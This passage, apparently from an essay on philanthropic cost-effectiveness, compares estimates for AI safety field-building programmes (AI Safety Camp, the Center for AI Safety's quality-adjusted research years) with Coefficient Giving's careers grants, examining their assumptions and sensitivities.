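Arb compared this with the LTFF's grants for people learning AI safety skills, which cost about $53,000 for a year. The camp looks cheaper in the main estimate and slightly more expensive in the pessimistic one. But the $53,000 pays for a year's study whether or not the person becomes a researcher. If only half of the recipients do so because of the grant, each added researcher costs $106,000, which makes the camp look better. The camp's figure, however, leaves out what other funders later spend on the same people. If a participant needs a year's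 stipend after the camp, adding her to the field costs up to $83,000, including the camp's $30,000.

The share of participants who became researchers is the least certain number. Five per cent of 101 people is about five, and if it was exactly five, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6% to 11%. At $3,000 per participant, the cost per added researcher could be anywhere between $27,000 and $185,000 from chance alone. Arb also had to judge who would not have joined otherwise without a comparison group. It relied partly on participants' own answers, which have the usual survey biases. It did not try to measure how good the new researchers were, or whether they displaced others. It cautioned that its conclusion depends heavily on the reader's views about AI safety.

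The MATS leader guessed that the camp commissioned the assessment because it was short of money. If so, the organisers had a strong interest in a good result, which is a reason to check the inputs. The calculation is short enough for a sceptic to repeat with other numbers.

### Counting years of research

A cost per researcher treats a student on her first project as equal to a professor. Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) uses a finer unit, the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is a year of full-time work, 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, by a research scientist of average ability for machine learning. The scientist works now, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which is the study of how models withstand inputs designed to fool them. Other work counts for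 more or less than this standard:

QARYs per participant = role × ability × sum over 60 years of (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI)

A programme's benefit is the total quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) its participants produce with the programme, minus the total they would produce without it. Dividing that benefit by the programme's cost in millions of dollars gives QARYs per $1 million.

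Suppose a $100,000 programme reaches 100 scientists, and each has a 1% chance of switching from an irrelevant topic to adversarial robustness for the next 60 years. Before the adjustments for time and productivity, each scientist adds an expected 0.6 QARYs, so the programme adds 60, or 600 per $1 million.

The Center for AI Safety applied the full formula to a competition, a workshop and a social event, all at a leading machine-learning conference. In the competition, the Trojan Detection Challenge, teams worked on Trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model. It added its assumptions one group at a time, which makes it possible to see where the differences come from:

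| QARYs per $1 million, after adding | Competition ($65,000) | Workshop ($110,000) | Social event ($5,200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of participants | 1,800 | 3,100 | 34,000 |
| Participants' roles | 690 | 6,500 | 77,000 |
| Relevance of their topics | 5,500 | 47,000 | 394,000 |
| Productivity, leaving AI and time discount | 390 | 3,300 | 29,000 |

In the last row, the social event does about 74 times as well as the competition. Price accounts for a factor of 19, because the social event cost about $15 per participant and the competition about $300. Weighting participants by role multiplies the gap by almost six, because the Center counts a professor as ten scientists and an engineer or doctoral student as a tenth of a scientist, and the competition attracted a much larger share of engineers. Adjusting for the relevance of people's topics then narrows the gap by about a third,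 and the last group of assumptions hardly changes it.

The social event's estimated benefit is hard to believe when divided among its guests. The estimate of 150 QARYs for about 350 guests works out to about 0.43 QARYs each, or five months of an average scientist's work, though some guests stayed for little more than five minutes. The Center assumed that the event very slightly shifted what people worked on for years afterwards. Multiplied by many years, many guests and the weight of ten for professors, a tiny shift becomes a large benefit, but the benefit is zero if the event didn't change anyone's research.

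The Center for AI Safety estimated these shifts rather than measuring them. It asked people who knew the programmes what they believed and adjusted the answers for consistency. It says this is not a robust way to estimate such an important number, and recommends comparing participants' research before and after a programme with that of a control group. The figures concern the Center's own programmes, and they are forecasts because it evaluated the programmes as if they had not happened yet.

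Even a stated percentage shift in research can be ambiguous. The Center assumed that before the competition, scientists, professors and doctoral students spent half their research on Trojans and half on other topics. It considers Trojans ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, and the other topics a tenth as relevant. If adversarial robustness counts as 1, the average relevance of their research is 5.05. In the Center's estimate, 2% of their research then moves to Trojans, and the average rises to 5.15. Moving 2% of all their research would raise it to about 5.25, so the 2% probably applies only to the half spent on other topics. Applying it to all their research would roughly double the lasting benefit.

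### How far one assumption can move the answer

The Center for AI Safety ran a sensitivity analysis, varying wages, team sizes and the mix of participants to see how much its results changed. The results for the competition and the workshop stayed fairly stable, but the social event's did not. Fixed costs take up about half of the event's $5,200 budget, so if staff time costs more than expected, there may be no money left for guests.

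The relevance of a topic matters far more. The Center estimates that a programme's benefit could differ more than a thousandfold between two plausible views of its topic's relevance. It modelled an imaginary competition on making AI systems less inclined to seek power, a topic it considers a hundred times as relevant as adversarial robustness. This competition would spend $15,000 less on prizes than the real one on Trojans, yet its estimated benefit is 490 QARYs, compared with 26 for the real one. Someone who considers research on the two topics equally useful would see no such advantage.

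The time discount has a large effect on the totals. The Center values research 20% less for each year it lies in the future, so a year of work eight years from now counts for only about 17% of a year of work today. It does so because new research fields often grow exponentially, and an early entrant can influence many later ones. It thinks even 30% is plausible. Others argue that the best safety research will need more advanced models and ideas that do not exist yet, which would make later work more valuable. The Center's choice does not affect the order of the three conference programmes, which all aim to change research straight away, but it matters when comparing them with programmes for students, whose research comes years later.

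### Converting the camp's figure into QARYs

Suppose each researcher whom AI Safety Camp adds produces 10 QARYs. At $30,000 per added researcher, the camp would produce about 333 QARYs per $1 million, compared with 390 for the competition. The Center for AI Safety's figure for paying an exceptionally able scientist to work on Trojans for a year is 84 QARYs for $500,000, or 168 per $1 million, about half the camp's rate.

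The 10 is an assumption, so a reader needs to know what would make it true. With a 20% discount, ten years of steady work starting today counts as about four years. To reach 10 QARYs, each of her years must count as 2.5 before the discount, for example because an average scientist works on a topic 2.5 times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Keeping that 2.5 and the $30,000 fixed gives these results in QARYs per $1 million:

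| Time she works in AI safety | Nobody would have joined anyway | Half would have joined anyway | 80% would have joined anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 182 | 91 | 36 |
| 10 years | 333 | 167 | 67 |
| 30 years | 373 | 187 | 75 |
| 30 years, with no time discount | 2,500 | 1,250 | 500 |

Arb meant to count only people who would not have joined otherwise, so the first column uses its estimate unchanged. The other columns show the results if that estimate was too high. With the discount, a thirty-year career is worth little more than a ten-year one. Removing the discount makes the thirty-year career worth almost seven times as much.

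The columns also assume that people who would have joined anyway would have joined at the same time. If they would have joined a year later, the camp still gets credit for the extra year, worth about 2.2 QARYs, or more than a fifth of the ten-year total. If that was true of half the researchers, the figure for a ten-year career would be about 204 instead of 167.

Changing the cost per researcher widens the range further. At $60,000 the lowest entry falls to about 18, and at $12,000 the highest rises to 6,250. If the new researchers became engineers, every entry would be a tenth as large under the Center's weight for that role. A funder could therefore accept everything Arb observed and still rank the camp far above or far below the competition.

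### Coefficient Giving's $5,500 per dollar

Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) announced $13.1 million in grants to 28 organisations that help people into careers with more social benefit, and projected that every dollar would create about $5,500 of social benefit. The grants cover several causes, including global health, farm animal welfare, climate and global catastrophic risks. Thirteen of the 28 are not tied to any cause, and global health is the most common focus of the rest, so readers can infer little from the figure about AI safety in particular.

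The $5,500 is in a unit that Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* defines as the benefit of giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The funder assumes that a 1% rise in income is worth the same to everyone, so a dollar is worth about 100 times as much to someone living on $500 a year. It values a year of healthy life at about $100,000 in this unit, so at $5,500 per dollar, a healthy year costs about $18. The funder's minimum for most grants of this kind is around $2,000 per dollar, or $50 per healthy year.

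The general formula comes from Hickman (2025), in *Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing*:

social return = benefit per year × years of benefit × chance of success ÷ cost

For a careers grant, the main benefit is what the person's work does for other people, and the years counted are those she stays in the new job. If other funders pay part of the cost, Coefficient Giving usually takes only its share of the credit. For career-advice programmes, it estimated how many career changes each budget would produce and compared the results with its minimum.

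Suppose a programme spends $20,000 for each career change it causes. At $5,500 of value per dollar spent, each change is worth $110 million in the funder's unit. A $55,000 grant that just met the funder's minimum of $2,000 per dollar would produce the same value. A person who moves into a good global health job could plausibly do as much good as that grant. The figure looks so large mainly because the funder believes its ordinary grants already do enormous good.

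Coefficient Giving also knows least about the value of each change. Its *Going Bigger* (2026), published a few months before it announced the grants, lists "How much should we value different types of career shifts?" as an open question. Coefficient Giving also asked there whether it was being drawn towards work that is easier to evaluate. It calls the $5,500 average early and uncertain, and its estimates cover only about 85% of the grants. If the other 15% hold the same share of the money and achieve nothing, the average falls to about $4,700.

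The average could also depend heavily on a few grants. Coefficient Giving weighted each estimate by the size of the grant. If 90% of the money went to grants at $2,000 per dollar and 10% to grants at $37,000, the average would be $5,500. The announcement does not give estimates for individual grants, so outsiders can't check whether the real spread looks like this.

The estimates for funded grants are probably too high on average, even if staff made no systematic mistakes, because those estimates helped decide which applicants got money. Suppose every applicant would produce $3,000 per dollar, but staff estimate half of them at $1,500 and half at $6,000. If the minimum falls between those two figures, only the applicants estimated at $6,000 get grants, and the funder reports an average of $6,000 for grants that will achieve $3,000. Checking estimates against results a few years later would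 show how large this effect is.

### When small changes reverse a decision

Coefficient Giving's *How We Use Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations in Our Grantmaking* (2025) has examples of such estimates for grants outside AI safety. One is based on the record of a fundraising group, under the pseudonym Giving Ground, that spent about $300,000 and raised about $800,000 for effective charities. A survey of its donors suggested that 15% of the money came from people who already knew about effective giving, so the funder subtracted that share. This left $2.27 raised for every $1 spent, above the minimum of $2 for such groups. The group would have missed the minimum if the share had been above 25%, so a funder would want to know how reliable the survey was before trusting the result.

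A second example is a $350,000 grant for a method of detecting lead in paint with a handheld scanner, which Coefficient Giving estimated at about $6,500 per dollar. Staff gave most of their assumptions a range, and the estimate stayed above $2,000 when they moved any one of them to its pessimistic end. But several assumptions can be wrong at once. Staff assumed that countries with 20% of the problem would adopt the method and that developing it deserved 10% of the credit for the benefits, and their pessimistic values were half of these. If both pessimistic values are right, the estimate falls to a quarter, or about $1,600, which is below the minimum. With every range at its pessimistic end, it falls to about $530.

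The funder considers the grantee's leadership, track record and hard-to-model benefits alongside these calculations. It can still use the calculations to decide what to find out next. In the table for AI Safety Camp, varying the share of people who would have joined anyway changes the result fivefold, while assuming a thirty-year career instead of a ten-year one changes it by only 12% at a 20% discount. A funder that accepts the discount should pay for a study of near-miss applicants before a long-term survey of who stays in the field.

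### Comparing like with like

The figures are most reliable when a funder compares similar programmes, because the same errors affect both sides. If two training camps recruit the same kind of people for the same kind of research, the value of a QARY and the time discount cancel out. The comparison then depends on the cost per participant and how many people each camp brings into the field, and a funder can hope to measure both.

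The comparison between the social event and the workshop is weaker because they are such different experiences. The social event comes out about nine times better, assuming it influences people's later research nearly as much as the workshop does. If its influence is less than about a ninth of what was assumed, the workshop comes out better. That is quite possible, since some workshop participants wrote and submitted papers.

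Multiplying any of these figures by a larger budget is a common mistake. The social event's rate is 29,000 QARYs per $1 million, but spending $1 million on social events would add fewer than that because only so many people at a conference might come. The Center for AI Safety expects the social event to scale much less well than the workshop, and even the workshop has diminishing returns. In its model, a $35,000 workshop produces 250 QARYs and a $110,000 one produces 360, so the additional $75,000 adds 110 QARYs. That is about 1,500 per $1 million, less than half the larger workshop's average of 3,300. A funder deciding whether to increase a budget needs the rate for the additional money.

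QARYs also leave out most influence on companies and governments. Persuading a company to delay an unsafe model or drafting a good law adds no research, so it counts as zero. QARYs don't easily capture harm either. The lowest relevance in the Center's examples is zero, so a graduate who goes on to make models more capable counts the same as one who leaves the field.

Putting AI safety grants on the same scale as global health would require a value for a QARY. At 333 QARYs per $1 million, the camp would reach Coefficient Giving's minimum of $2,000 per dollar if each QARY were worth about $6 million in Coefficient Giving's unit, or 60 years of healthy life. Suppose human extinction would cost eight billion people 30 healthy years each. A QARY would then be worth 60 healthy years if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in four billion. Someone who thinks safety research helps at all could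 easily believe in an effect that small, or in one a thousand times larger. Someone who thinks the camp speeds up dangerous AI could believe in an equally small effect in the other direction. No evidence from the camp could show which of them is right.
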